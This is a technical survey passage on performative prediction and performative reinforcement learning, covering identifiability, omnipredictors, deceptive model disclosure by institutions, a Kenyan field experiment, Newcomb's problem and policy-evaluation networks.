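|---|---|
| Parameters | A bank publishes its formula, and some people refuse to apply because it has a weight for marital status |
| Whole function | A navigation app sends drivers down a side road, and each journey time depends on what the app told everyone else |
| One person's score | A teacher sees that a pupil has a high predicted grade and expects more of her |
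| Decision | A school tutors every pupil below a cutoff, and the tutoring helps equally whatever the score was |
| Announcement or guess | An economic forecast changes how much people spend |

For a person with given features, the parameters determine the function, the function determines the score, and the score determines the decision, so each step can only remove detail. The evaluation vector comes between the whole function and the single score. An announcement falls outside this sequence because an institution can announce a rule it doesn't use.

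Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that economists from Morgenstern onwards studied a central, public forecast, whereas performative prediction usually concerns a model's separate predictions about individuals.

### When only the outcome responds

Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, studied the case in which a prediction or decision changes only the outcome of the person it concerns. A person's features x come from a fixed population, the institution chooses a prediction or decision ŷ, and the outcome is 1 with probability p*(x, ŷ). Their example is the early warning systems that American school districts use to find pupils who may not graduate. A warning can bring a pupil extra help and so affect whether she graduates, but it can't change her past test scores.

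Outcome performativity excludes strategic classification. Chen and colleagues study the reverse setting, in which people change their features but the treatment effect at each feature value x stays the same.

Nobody moves from one x to another, so a decision at one x has no effect on the data at any other x. Munro's strategic term is therefore zero. The institution can find the best decision for each x separately, and those decisions remain best if the mix of people changes.

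Which label is best depends on the loss. Suppose a pupil has a 60% chance of graduating without tutoring and a 90% chance with it, and the school tutors everyone it labels "at risk". If "at risk" means the school expects her not to graduate, that label will be wrong 90% of the time, while "on track" will be wrong 40% of the time. A school that minimises errors will therefore call her "on track" and withhold the tutoring, while a school that maximises graduations will call her "at risk" and tutor her.

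### Separating the prediction from the features

A bank could evaluate a new model without deploying it if it knew

M(x, ŷ) = the expected outcome for a person with features x if the bank sets their prediction to ŷ.

The bank would only have to plug in the new model's predictions as ŷ. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* studies when the bank can learn M from existing records by fitting a model that takes both x and ŷ as inputs.

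The difficulty is that the deployed model normally calculates ŷ from x. Suppose x is a borrower's debt, y is the amount that goes unpaid, and in truth y = 2x + 0.5ŷ, because a higher prediction brings a higher interest rate. If the deployed model predicts ŷ = 2x, every record will satisfy y = 3x, apart from noise. Several explanations fit equally well, but they disagree about what would happen under a new model that predicts ŷ = x:

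| Explanation | Fit to the old records | Forecast under the new model |
|---|---|---|
| y = 2x + 0.5ŷ (true) | Perfect | 2.5x |
| y = 3x | Perfect | 3x |
| y = 1.5ŷ | Perfect | 1.5x |

More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because the paper proves that M is not identifiable from a deterministic predictor without further assumptions. In its simulations with census data, a linear regression attributed the whole outcome to the prediction, as in the last row of the table. Its forecasts for a new model were worse than those of a regression that left out the predictions.

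If the prediction adds αŷ to the outcome, ignoring this effect raises the squared error by α² times the average squared difference between the old and new predictions. Averaging over the original population is the right way to measure the distance between the two prediction functions here, because nobody changes their features.

The paper gives three conditions under which M can be learned from the records. The most reliable is randomness in the predictions. If the bank adds noise to ŷ, borrowers with the same debt get different predictions, and the bank can compare what happens to them. Noise within a narrow range supports conclusions only about models close to the current one. In simulations with 200,000 records, a little noise was enough. Some institutions already add noise to protect privacy, but a lender would have to set interest rates partly at random, and the paper cites regulations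 that make this difficult. If the prediction affects people only through a decision, randomising the decision is enough.

Discrete predictions also help. Suppose the bank labels everyone with debt above some cutoff as high-risk. If defaults rise smoothly with debt except for a jump of five percentage points at the cutoff, the label is the likely cause of the jump. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It measures the label's effect near the cutoff, and the estimate applies to everyone else only if the effects of debt and of the label add together. The design also requires that people don't adjust their debt to get under the cutoff, because then those just below it may differ from those just above it in other ways.

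The remaining condition is overparameterisation, which here means that the deployed model is more complicated than the direct relation between features and outcomes. Suppose the bank predicts ŷ = 2x + x² and the records follow y = 3x + 0.5x². If the bank knows that debt itself has a linear effect, the curve must come from the predictions, so their coefficient is 0.5. But the bank can't confirm from the records that the direct effect is linear, and if that effect could also be curved, the bank couldn't tell how much of the curve comes from the predictions. A bank that uses a large neural network can't assume that the direct relation between features and default is simpler than the network.

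All three methods need a record of what the deployed model predicted for each person, which few public datasets contain. The paper recommends changing models in small steps, because forecasts for a very different model depend more on the assumptions.

### One trial for many objectives

Kim and Perdomo start from a trial in which the institution assigns decisions at random. Under outcome performativity, a single trial can evaluate any number of rules. Suppose a school tutors a random half of its pupils. To evaluate a rule, it can look at the pupils whose random assignment matches what the rule would have decided. With two possible decisions, that is about half the pupils for every rule. The school doesn't have to deploy a rule to evaluate it, and finding a good one becomes ordinary supervised learning.

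In Munro's coupon example, the shop learned nothing from the same kind of trial about how many always-buyers would wait. The cases differ because customers could change their features to get a coupon, whereas pupils can't change their past grades.

Kim and Perdomo also want one predictor to serve many objectives, so that a school can change its loss without starting again. They call such a predictor a performative omnipredictor. Fitting a standard model to the trial data may not produce one. Suppose tutoring raises the graduation rate from 20% to 80% for half the pupils and lowers it from 80% to 20% for the other half. A logistic regression with terms for pupil type and tutoring, but no interaction between them, predicts 50% for everyone, so the school can't use it to decide which pupils to tutor.

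Their algorithm instead checks a predictor against a list of losses and a class of decision rules. If the predicted average loss differs from the true one by more than ε for some rule and loss, the algorithm corrects the predictor and checks again. It makes at most on the order of 1/ε² corrections. The checks include the rules one would choose using the predictor.

When no such errors remain, the recommended rule's true loss is at most ε higher than predicted, and any competing rule's true loss is at most ε lower than predicted. Since the recommended rule has the lowest predicted loss, its true loss is within 2ε of that of the best rule in the class. This holds for every loss on the list, even though the predictor may be wrong about many individual pupils.

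Unlike the convergence theorems for retraining, the result holds however strongly decisions affect outcomes. With an extension of the algorithm, the guarantee also holds when the mix of people changes for reasons unrelated to the model, provided the designer lists the possible changes in advance. The guarantee covers only bounded losses and a finite set of decisions, and the institution must be willing to make decisions at random.

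Accuracy alone is a weak requirement when predictions influence outcomes. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence the data, but that such predictions are often undesirable. For example, suppose teachers put more effort into pupils with good forecasts, so that a pupil has a 90% chance of graduating if her forecast is 90%, but a 30% chance if it is 30%. Either forecast would be accurate, but the lower one would make her much less likely to graduate.

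### When people have to guess the rule

Strategic classification normally assumes that people know the rule. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* mentions earlier work in which people respond to an estimate of the rule, perhaps formed by trying the system several times. A rule that works well when people know it can fail badly when they have to estimate it.

In Bong's example, treatment helps people whose original score is at least 0, and people will raise their score by up to 1 to get it. A threshold of 1 therefore works, because only those whom treatment would help reach it. If the planner keeps the threshold secret and people believe it is 0, those who start between 0 and 1 see no need to change, and the planner turns them away although treatment would have helped them. Those who start between −1 and 0 make the effort to raise their score to 0, and the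 planner turns them away too.

In this example the features depend on what people believe, while the decisions depend on the actual policy. If b is what people believe about the rule, the performative value is

V(π, b) = E over x from D(b) of π(x)τ(x, b).

The treatment effect τ depends on b because people's beliefs affect who reports which features. Two deployments of the same policy π can therefore produce different data if people learned different things about it. A bank that trains a behaviour model while its rule is secret can't safely use the model after publishing the rule.

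### Publishing one model and using another

An institution that can influence b has a reason to lie. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, first released in 2025, studies an institution that discloses one model, θ_D, and makes its decisions with another, θ_M. Its expected loss is the decoupled performative risk, DPR(θ_D, θ_M). Jagadeesan and colleagues used this quantity to score one model on data collected while another was deployed, but here both models are in use at once. The decoupled optimum is the pair with the lowest risk. Its risk can't be higher than that of the performative optimum, because the institution could choose θ_D = θ_M.

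The one-number bank shows how much a lie can be worth. Applicants prepare for the advertised loan θ_D, so z = 1 + 0.25θ_D, and the bank then chooses the actual loan:

| Advertised loan | Actual loan | Resulting z | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Unlike an honest bank, a dishonest one can cut its loans to 1.5 without lowering z, and make an extra 0.125. If it advertises 4, it earns twice an honest bank's profit on loans of the same size.

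The paper proves that the gain from decoupling is at least

(γ/2)·‖θ_PO − θ_BR‖²,

where γ is the strong convexity of the loss, θ_PO is the performative optimum, and θ_BR is the best model for the data that θ_PO brings about. For the bank this is ½ × 0.5², or 0.125, the gain in the second row. So under this condition on the loss, an institution gains from deception whenever its performative optimum isn't stable.

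In one simulation, an airline advertises one set of prices and charges another. A typical product has a baseline price of 6 and a demand of 9 at that price, and the airline can change either price by up to 5. Demand falls by 1.5 for each unit increase in the advertised price. An airline that charges what it advertises does best at the baseline price, with a revenue of 54. If it instead advertises a price of 1 and charges 11, it sells 16.5 units and its revenue rises to 181.5. The incentive to deceive is real, but the size of the gain means little because the simulation assumes that everyone attracted by a price of 1 will pay 11.

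The paper then adds a deception cost, a penalty proportional to ‖θ_D − θ_M‖², to represent the risk of losing customers. A penalty on parameters has the same faults as a sensitivity bound on parameters. A bank would incur the penalty for publishing a copy of its network with the hidden units swapped, even though every applicant would get the same loan. The paper also proposes a perceived deception cost, which is the average difference between the two models' outputs. If this average is at most c′ and the loss changes by at most L per unit of prediction, the institution can gain at most c′L from deception.

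In simulations of pricing and lending, a weak penalty left a large gap between the two models, and a strong penalty reduced the institution's performance. An institution that sets its own penalty would therefore choose a weak one. The researchers conclude that reputation won't protect users and that regulators should treat a misleading model like a misleading advertisement. They reject the argument that unhappy users can leave, because people often have no real alternative in credit, hiring, insurance or public services.

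Deception also makes people go to the trouble of making changes that don't help them. An applicant might sell shares to satisfy the published model and still be refused by the real one. Keeping the rule secret can have the same effect if she guesses wrong, but then the bank hasn't told her to sell. The theoretical model doesn't include learning, which limits deception. If enough applicants meet the published criteria and don't get loans, others will stop believing the criteria, and the data will no longer follow θ_D.

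### A field experiment with disclosed rules

An experiment in Kenya provides direct evidence on how people respond to disclosed and undisclosed rules. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) built a smartphone app that records how people use their phones and pays them according to what it predicts about them. They modelled the app on lending apps that calculate credit scores from phone records. The 2020 version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, reports 1,557 participants.

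The online appendix to Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) describes how the app gave each participant a randomly chosen challenge every week. In control weeks, people received 50 Kenyan shillings for accepting a challenge that required nothing. Other challenges paid people for a single behaviour, for example three shillings for each text sent in the evening, up to 1,000 shillings. The researchers varied the rate at random, and sometimes made it negative, to measure how easily people could change each behaviour.

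They assumed that moving a behaviour k units from its natural level costs a person ck²/2. Someone who earns β per unit then changes the behaviour by β/c. People respond the same way in the credit simulation of Perdomo and colleagues, except that here c can differ between behaviours and between people. The estimated c was 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls, so the same payment per unit would produce about 14 times as many extra texts as extra calls. The estimated c was far higher for some other measures, such as average call length.

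Asking people what they would do was a poor substitute for the experiment. Their answers implied that calls were only 1.4 times as hard to change as texts.

The researchers used these costs to train what they call strategy-robust rules. An ordinary linear rule fits weights β to people's natural behaviour x. A robust rule fits them to the behaviour that the rule itself would cause:

minimise E[(y − α − βᵀ(x + C⁻¹β))²],

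where y is the quantity to predict, such as income, α is a constant, and C is a matrix of costs. The weights appear twice, as in the performative risk, so the solution is the performative optimum if the estimated response is right. It relies less on behaviours that people can easily fake.

In the final phase, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use looked like that of a particular type of person, such as a high earner. The researchers randomly assigned an ordinary or a robust rule, and randomly decided whether to disclose it. People who were shown the rule saw its formula in everyday language, with sliders that showed the payment for different amounts of each behaviour.

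Disclosure reduced the performance of the ordinary rules by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and that of the robust rules by 9.3% (standard error 4.2). The robust rules thus eliminated 59% of the loss from disclosure, though this share is uncertain (standard error 18.7 points). They also performed better on average than the ordinary rules when real money was at stake.

In the undisclosed groups, the policy had no separate effect on behaviour, because participants couldn't tell until payday whether an ordinary or a robust rule would determine their payment. Björkegren and colleagues therefore combined the data from the two groups. They also made sure that nobody who had seen a formula later faced a secret rule for the same characteristic.

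This is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring a distribution map with real people, but it isn't a test of lending. The app openly invited people to imitate a high earner, and they had only a week to do it. Making more calls didn't raise anyone's income, so the experiment covers people who change only how they appear to the algorithm, the case that Chen and colleagues exclude. Because the rules were linear, the weights in the disclosed formula were both the parameters and the rewards for each behaviour. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would respond to the parameters or the rewards if the two differed.

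### Choosing the input

If two deployments have the same value of s, the input to a policy-conditioned model, they should produce the same data, apart from chance and outside events. In the Kenya example, where the rules were secret, s meets this requirement if it is what the app told people. In the navigation example, s can't be one driver's predicted journey time. Two versions of the app could both predict 20 minutes for her on the side road, but if only one of them sends a thousand other drivers there, her journey will take longer under that version.

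The parameters usually pass if the institution also keeps its announcements the same, but they are rarely the best choice. A less detailed input that also passes has the same value under many more policies, so the bank can use records from one policy to learn about another. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* makes the similar point that its method would also work with other summaries of the model, such as the predictions for a person's neighbours, and that knowing more about how people respond makes it easier to pick a summary that needs little data.

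A bank can test s by giving comparable groups two policies that have the same s but differ in other ways. For example, it could offer both groups the same loans but explain the policy to one with a one-page scorecard and to the other with a long technical document. If applicants respond differently, s has to include the explanation as well as the policy. If they respond alike, the test supports s only for those two policies.

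Sometimes people respond to different things at different times. A loan applicant reads the announced criteria before she applies, and learns her interest rate afterwards. If a is the announcement and r is her rate, a suitable model is

p(x, y | a, r) = p(x | a)·p(y | x, r).

An applicant's features depend on what the bank told her, and her repayment depends on what it charges her. If applicants change only the features they report, the distribution of repayment given features x must also depend on the announcement a, because the announcement affects which people report x.

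## Policies that act over time in an environment that responds to them

After a bank grants a loan, it has to decide every month how to treat the borrower, and each decision affects what the borrower does next. Reinforcement learning deals with such repeated decisions. Its standard model, the Markov decision process, has states s, actions a, a reward r(s, a) and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a policy is its expected total reward, where a reward k steps in the future is multiplied by γᵏ and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

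Suppose a borrower is either on time or late. In an on-time month the bank earns 10, and the borrower has a 10% chance of being late the next month. In a late month the bank can charge a fee, which earns 2 but leaves the borrower only a 50% chance of catching up by the next month. Or it can waive the fee, which earns nothing but ensures the borrower catches up by then. Borrowers are late in 17% of months if the bank always charges, and in 9% if it always waives. The policy changes how often each state occurs, but the transition rule stays the same, as ordinary reinforcement learning assumes.

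Now suppose borrowers learn how the bank treats late payers. If it always waives the fee, they take less care, and an on-time borrower's chance of being late the next month rises to 50%. The bank's average monthly earnings then depend both on what it does and on what borrowers have come to expect:

| | Borrowers expect the fee | Borrowers expect a waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Bank always charges | 8.67 | 6.00 |
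| Bank always waives | 9.09 | 6.67 |

In *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023), the reward and the transition rule are functions of the deployed policy, written r_π and P_π. Let V(π; π′) be the value of following π in the environment that π′ brings about. The performative value of π is V(π; π), shown on the table's diagonal. As before, an optimal policy has the highest performative value, and a stable policy is the best one for the environment it brings about.

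Waiving earns more in both columns, so a bank that retrains on its records will start waiving fees and end up earning 6.67. That policy is stable, but always charging earns 8.67 and is the best policy if lateness rises in proportion to the share of fees waived.

### When repeated optimisation converges

Mandal and colleagues describe a policy by its occupancy measure d(s, a), the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. The total reward is then the sum of d(s, a)·r(s, a). In each round of their method, the learner deploys a policy, observes the resulting rewards and transitions, and finds the d that maximises

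Σ d(s, a)·r(s, a) − (λ/2)·Σ d(s, a)².

The penalty λ adds curvature, as strong convexity did in the theorems on prediction. Let ε_r and ε_p limit how far the rewards and transition probabilities can move per unit of change in d, and let S be the number of states. Mandal and colleagues prove that the process converges to a stable point of the penalised problem if

λ > 12·S^(3/2)·(2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴.

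With ten states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, the bound requires λ to be above about two million. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total reward can't exceed 10, so it would hardly influence the result, and the learner would spread its visits as evenly as the transitions allow. But the bound is a worst case, and the experiments used much smaller penalties. They simulated one agent steering an actor across a grid while others could vote to override its moves. With λ = 1, retraining failed to converge only when the other agents' response was close to a sudden switch.

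Like an average over the original population, d gives little weight to rare cases. If borrowers are almost never late, switching from charging to waiving barely changes d, so the theorem applies only if borrowers hardly respond to the switch.

A learner with limited data faces a further problem because it sees only the states and actions its own policy produces. A bank that always charges the fee learns nothing about how quickly borrowers catch up after a waiver. Mandal and colleagues therefore assume that the deployed policy sometimes does whatever the best policy for the new environment would do.

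### Mixtures of policies

Farina and Perdomo showed that in prediction, a mixture of models can be stable however strongly people respond. Mandal (2026) proves in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* that this is only partly true for policies that act over time.

A policy can be bad in states it never reaches. Suppose a bank never offers second loans, and its policy for managing them would lose money. Offering them without managing them better would be a mistake, and better management alone would change nothing, since nobody has a second loan. Doing both might be profitable. A policy is locally stable if no small change improves it in its own environment, and this bank's policy can be locally stable. It is globally stable only if no other policy, however different, would do better in that environment.

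Mandal gives an algorithm whose mixture of policies approaches local stability in any environment, even one that responds in jumps. After T rounds, the gap is of order 1/√T. He also constructs an environment in which every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount. If the transition rules that different policies bring about all lie within distance ε_P of one another, the gap to global stability shrinks to at most order γε_P/(1 − γ)³, even if the rules jump within that range. If the learner sees only its own trajectories, no algorithm can guarantee a gap below order γε_P/(1 − γ).

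### A policy gradient that includes the response

Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, derive the gradient of the performative value for policies that act over time. (*Simulating Eutopia* used their method.) In a slightly different form from theirs, the gradient is

E Σ γᵗ·[A(s_t, a_t)·∇log π(a_t | s_t) + ∇r(s_t, a_t) + γV(s_{t+1})·∇log P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)],

where t counts time steps, V(s) is the expected future reward from state s, and the advantage A(s, a) is how much better action a is than the policy's average action in s. The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The other two are the effects of θ on the rewards and on the transitions. For the bank, the first term favours waiving the fee, but the last counts against it, because waivers make a move into the less valuable late state more likely.

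The paper's theorem puts A(s_t, a_t) in the last term in place of γV(s_{t+1}). Taken literally, the term would average to zero, because A(s_t, a_t) doesn't depend on the borrower's next state. The algorithm avoids this problem by using the observed rewards that followed. It still needs ∇r and ∇log P, so someone has to supply a model of how the environment responds.

The convergence theorems use softmax policies, which store a score θ for every state and action:

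π(a | s) = exp(θ_{s,a}) / Σ_b exp(θ_{s,b}).

Adding a constant to all the scores at one state changes the parameters but not the policy. The policy takes the second action 73% of the time whether the scores are 0 and 1 or 5 and 6.

In their main worked case, however, Basu and colleagues make the reward for an action proportional to its raw score, up to a maximum. If the reward is a tenth of the score, raising the scores from (0, 1) to (5, 6) raises both rewards by 0.5 without changing any decisions. A learner could get the maximum reward everywhere without changing its policy, by adding a large enough constant to every score. The transitions also depend on the raw scores. No borrower would respond to these scores, since they are internal to the bank's software. The case also contradicts the paper's general assumption that rewards vary smoothly with the policy, because that assumption requires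 identical policies to get identical rewards.

The guarantee for this case is also weak. If rewards lie between −R and R, the method is guaranteed to get within about R/(1 − γ) of the optimum. Values lie between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ), so a policy with a value of zero, halfway up that range, would already satisfy the guarantee. The error in the more general theorem shrinks as the environment's response gets weaker.

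The experiments are more encouraging. Over 1,000 iterations and 20 random seeds, the method reached an average return of about 18, or 11 with a bonus for randomness, while the returns of two methods that aim for stability stayed close to zero. One of those two stabilized almost immediately, with changes in its occupancy measure below 10⁻¹⁴, so stability did not indicate a high return.

In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) avoid the redundant scores by optimising the action probabilities directly. Their algorithm also needs no model of the environment, because it deploys slightly altered policies and compares their values. They prove that it finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time if a bonus for randomness outweighs the environment's response. The value it optimises includes that bonus.

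This condition is very demanding. With ten states, four actions and γ = 0.9, a large enough bonus exists only if ε_p is below about 7 × 10⁻⁷, even when every policy visits all ten states equally often. Here ε_p is measured per unit of change in the action probabilities.

### Newcomb's problem

The bank that waives fees is in a position like that of the player in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains that two principles of choice conflict here. Taking both boxes is better whatever the opaque box contains, but people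 who take only the opaque box can expect to end up richer.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, treat this as a learning problem in which the reward depends on the policy as well as the action. Their predictor knows the policy's probabilities but not which action the policy will happen to pick. Let p be the probability of taking one box, and suppose the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. The player gets its contents either way and gets the extra $1,000 with probability 1 − p, so

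V(p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p).

For any fixed contents, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. The only stable policy is therefore p = 0, which earns $1,000, while the optimal policy is p = 1, which earns $1,000,000. The derivative of V has the same two terms as the performative gradient. The first is a loss of $1,000 per unit increase in p with the box's contents held fixed, and the second is a gain of $1,000,000 per unit because the box is full more often. A learner that uses only the first term moves steadily towards p = 0.

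A careful test of a proposed change can be wrong in the same way. *When Better Gets Worse* (2026) examines whether a replacement policy is still an improvement once the environment has responded to it. A player at p = 1 who tries taking both boxes while the predictor still expects one gains $1,000, but adopting that as the policy would lose $999,000.

The result changes if the predictor predicts the action itself. If it is right 99% of the time, taking one box earns $990,000 on average and taking both earns $11,000. An ordinary learner that averages the rewards for each action will then learn to take one box. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) similarly reports that its unmodified learning agents chose whatever maximised expected utility in a version of Newcomb's problem. Bell and colleagues think their version is more realistic for AI, because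 others may know the probabilities a program uses without being able to predict its random draws.

Their everyday example is a self-driving car. If the car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers don't know which it has chosen, careful driving may well look best. But once other drivers know that these cars always drive carefully, they cut in front of the cars. The A/B test in Munro's coupon example failed for the same reason.

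### What value-based learners can converge to

A value-based learner estimates the reward that follows each action in each state, and picks the action with the highest estimate increasingly often. Q-learning is the best-known example. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner converges to a policy, and its estimates become accurate for that policy, then in every state the learner visits infinitely often, the policy takes only actions that are best given the policy itself. Decision theorists call such a policy ratifiable. In a problem with one state, ratifiable means the same as performatively stable.

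The learner therefore can't converge to taking one box if it keeps trying both actions. If it stops exploring, its estimates only need to be accurate for the actions it still takes, and the theorem requires only that those actions be equally good. A learner that has only ever taken one box could continue to do so.

A ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, but it may be far from the best. Suppose a learner plays a game against a copy of itself, and each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 otherwise. Always choosing b is ratifiable, and so is choosing a with probability 1/3, which earns only 2/3 on average.

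The learner may also never converge. In the Death in Damascus problem, a traveller chooses between two cities, and Death goes to each city with the probability that the traveller's policy assigns to it. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, and it is also optimal. A learner that picks the action with the highest estimated value, except when it occasionally explores, never mixes evenly, so it can't converge. A softmax learner shifts gradually towards the action that looks better, and it reliably converged in an uneven version of this problem if it shifted slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which softmax learners almost surely never converge.

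They suggest learning the value of whole policies instead of single actions. In Newcomb's problem, a player who tries p = 0.2 and p = 0.4 earns $200,800 and $400,600 on average. The straight line through these points has a slope of 999,000, so its maximum is at p = 1, which is the correct choice. This is easy because a single number describes the policy. For a larger policy, the learner needs another way to input π to a predictive model.

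### Giving a whole policy to a model

*Policy Evaluation Networks* (Harb, Schaul and colleagues, 2020) represents a policy by its outputs on a small set of made-up states, called probe states, rather than by a list of its weights. A second network takes these outputs and predicts the policy's total reward. Training adjusts the probe states along with this network's weights, so they become states where a policy's behaviour is a good indicator of how well it will do. The learner can then improve a policy by following the gradient of the predicted reward, without running the policy in the environment again.

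They tested both inputs on CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. They generated 1,000 random policies, ran each for 100 episodes, and trained the predictor only on those that averaged 30 or less out of a possible 100. They then used the predictor to improve new random policies:

| Policy being improved | With weights as input | With probe outputs as input |
|---|---|---|
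| Linear | About 70 | About 70 |
| One hidden layer | Failed | Close to 100 |

The tie for linear policies is expected, because the output of a linear policy at a probe state is a weighted sum of its weights, which the first layer of the predictor could compute itself. For policies with a hidden layer of 30 units, the failure is more likely due to the order of the hidden units, which is arbitrary and differs from one random network to the next, than to the number of weights. The policy had about 200 weights, compared with 40 outputs from 20 probe states, and this difference seems too small to explain the failure.

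This evidence complements the experiment of Chen and colleagues, whose θ-input model had only 30 parameter vectors from a single training run. The CartPole experiment used many separately initialised networks, and raw weights still failed as input. *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* (2022) points out a related advantage of probes, which is that the gradient is zero along any change in the weights that leaves the probe outputs the same. For example, a reward model built on probe outputs could not reward a softmax policy for adding a constant to its scores.

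*General Policy Evaluation and Improvement by Learning to Identify Few But Crucial States* (Faccio, Ramesh et al., 2022) applied the method to policies with about 70,000 weights. For Swimmer, a simulated worm with two joints, the method represents a policy by its actions in 200 probe states, a total of 400 numbers. Unlike a model that takes a list of weights, the predictor also worked for a kind of policy that wasn't in its training data. With a predictor trained on neural networks guiding its updates, a linear policy reached a return of 345, compared with 360 for the best network in training.

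Faccio and colleagues also trained a new network to copy a near-optimal Swimmer policy at three of the learned probe states. The copy scored 355, against 364 for the original. Other tasks needed more probe states. For Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, the method needed at least 50 to reach a return above 2,000.

*Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (2024) applies the probes to networks that estimate the value of each action, and uses those estimates as the input. Because the probes record estimates rather than chosen actions, two networks can have different inputs even if they always choose the same action.

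In all these experiments, the environment did not change with the policy. The method could in principle predict performative value, which is also a function of the policy, but it might need different probes. Learned probes reflect differences that mattered among the training policies. If every past policy charged late borrowers the same fee, a probe for that fee would not help in training, and the model would miss the effect of a new policy that waives it. The evaluation vector of Chen and colleagues resembles a set of probe outputs, but the bank chooses the probes by working out which options each applicant could reach.

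A third way to describe a policy is by its recorded behavior. *Fast Adaptation via Policy-Dynamics Value Functions* (2020) computes an embedding, a short list of numbers, from a record of the states a policy visited and the actions it took. Records of the same policy had similar embeddings even when they came from different environments. This method is useful for someone who can't inspect the policy, such as a bank studying a competitor. But someone has to run the policy first, and the record doesn't show what the policy would do in states it never reached.

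The method also learns a separate embedding for the environment. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot walking in wind, that embedding also encoded information about the policy. Separating policy from environment would be even harder in an environment that responds, because each policy then occurs only in the environment it produces.

Whichever description e(π) the learner uses, it can predict more than total reward. A policy-conditioned environment model would estimate

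P(s′ | s, a, e(π)) and r(s, a, e(π)).

For the bank, e(π) could be a single probe output, the probability of waiving a late fee. Every month of every loan would then supply a training example, whereas a policy evaluation network gets only one average return per policy. The bank would still have to try several waiver rates to learn how borrowers respond to them. A policy that needs many probes could require too many deployments to be practical. At one policy a month, it would take 83 years to try as many policies as Harb and colleagues generated for CartPole.
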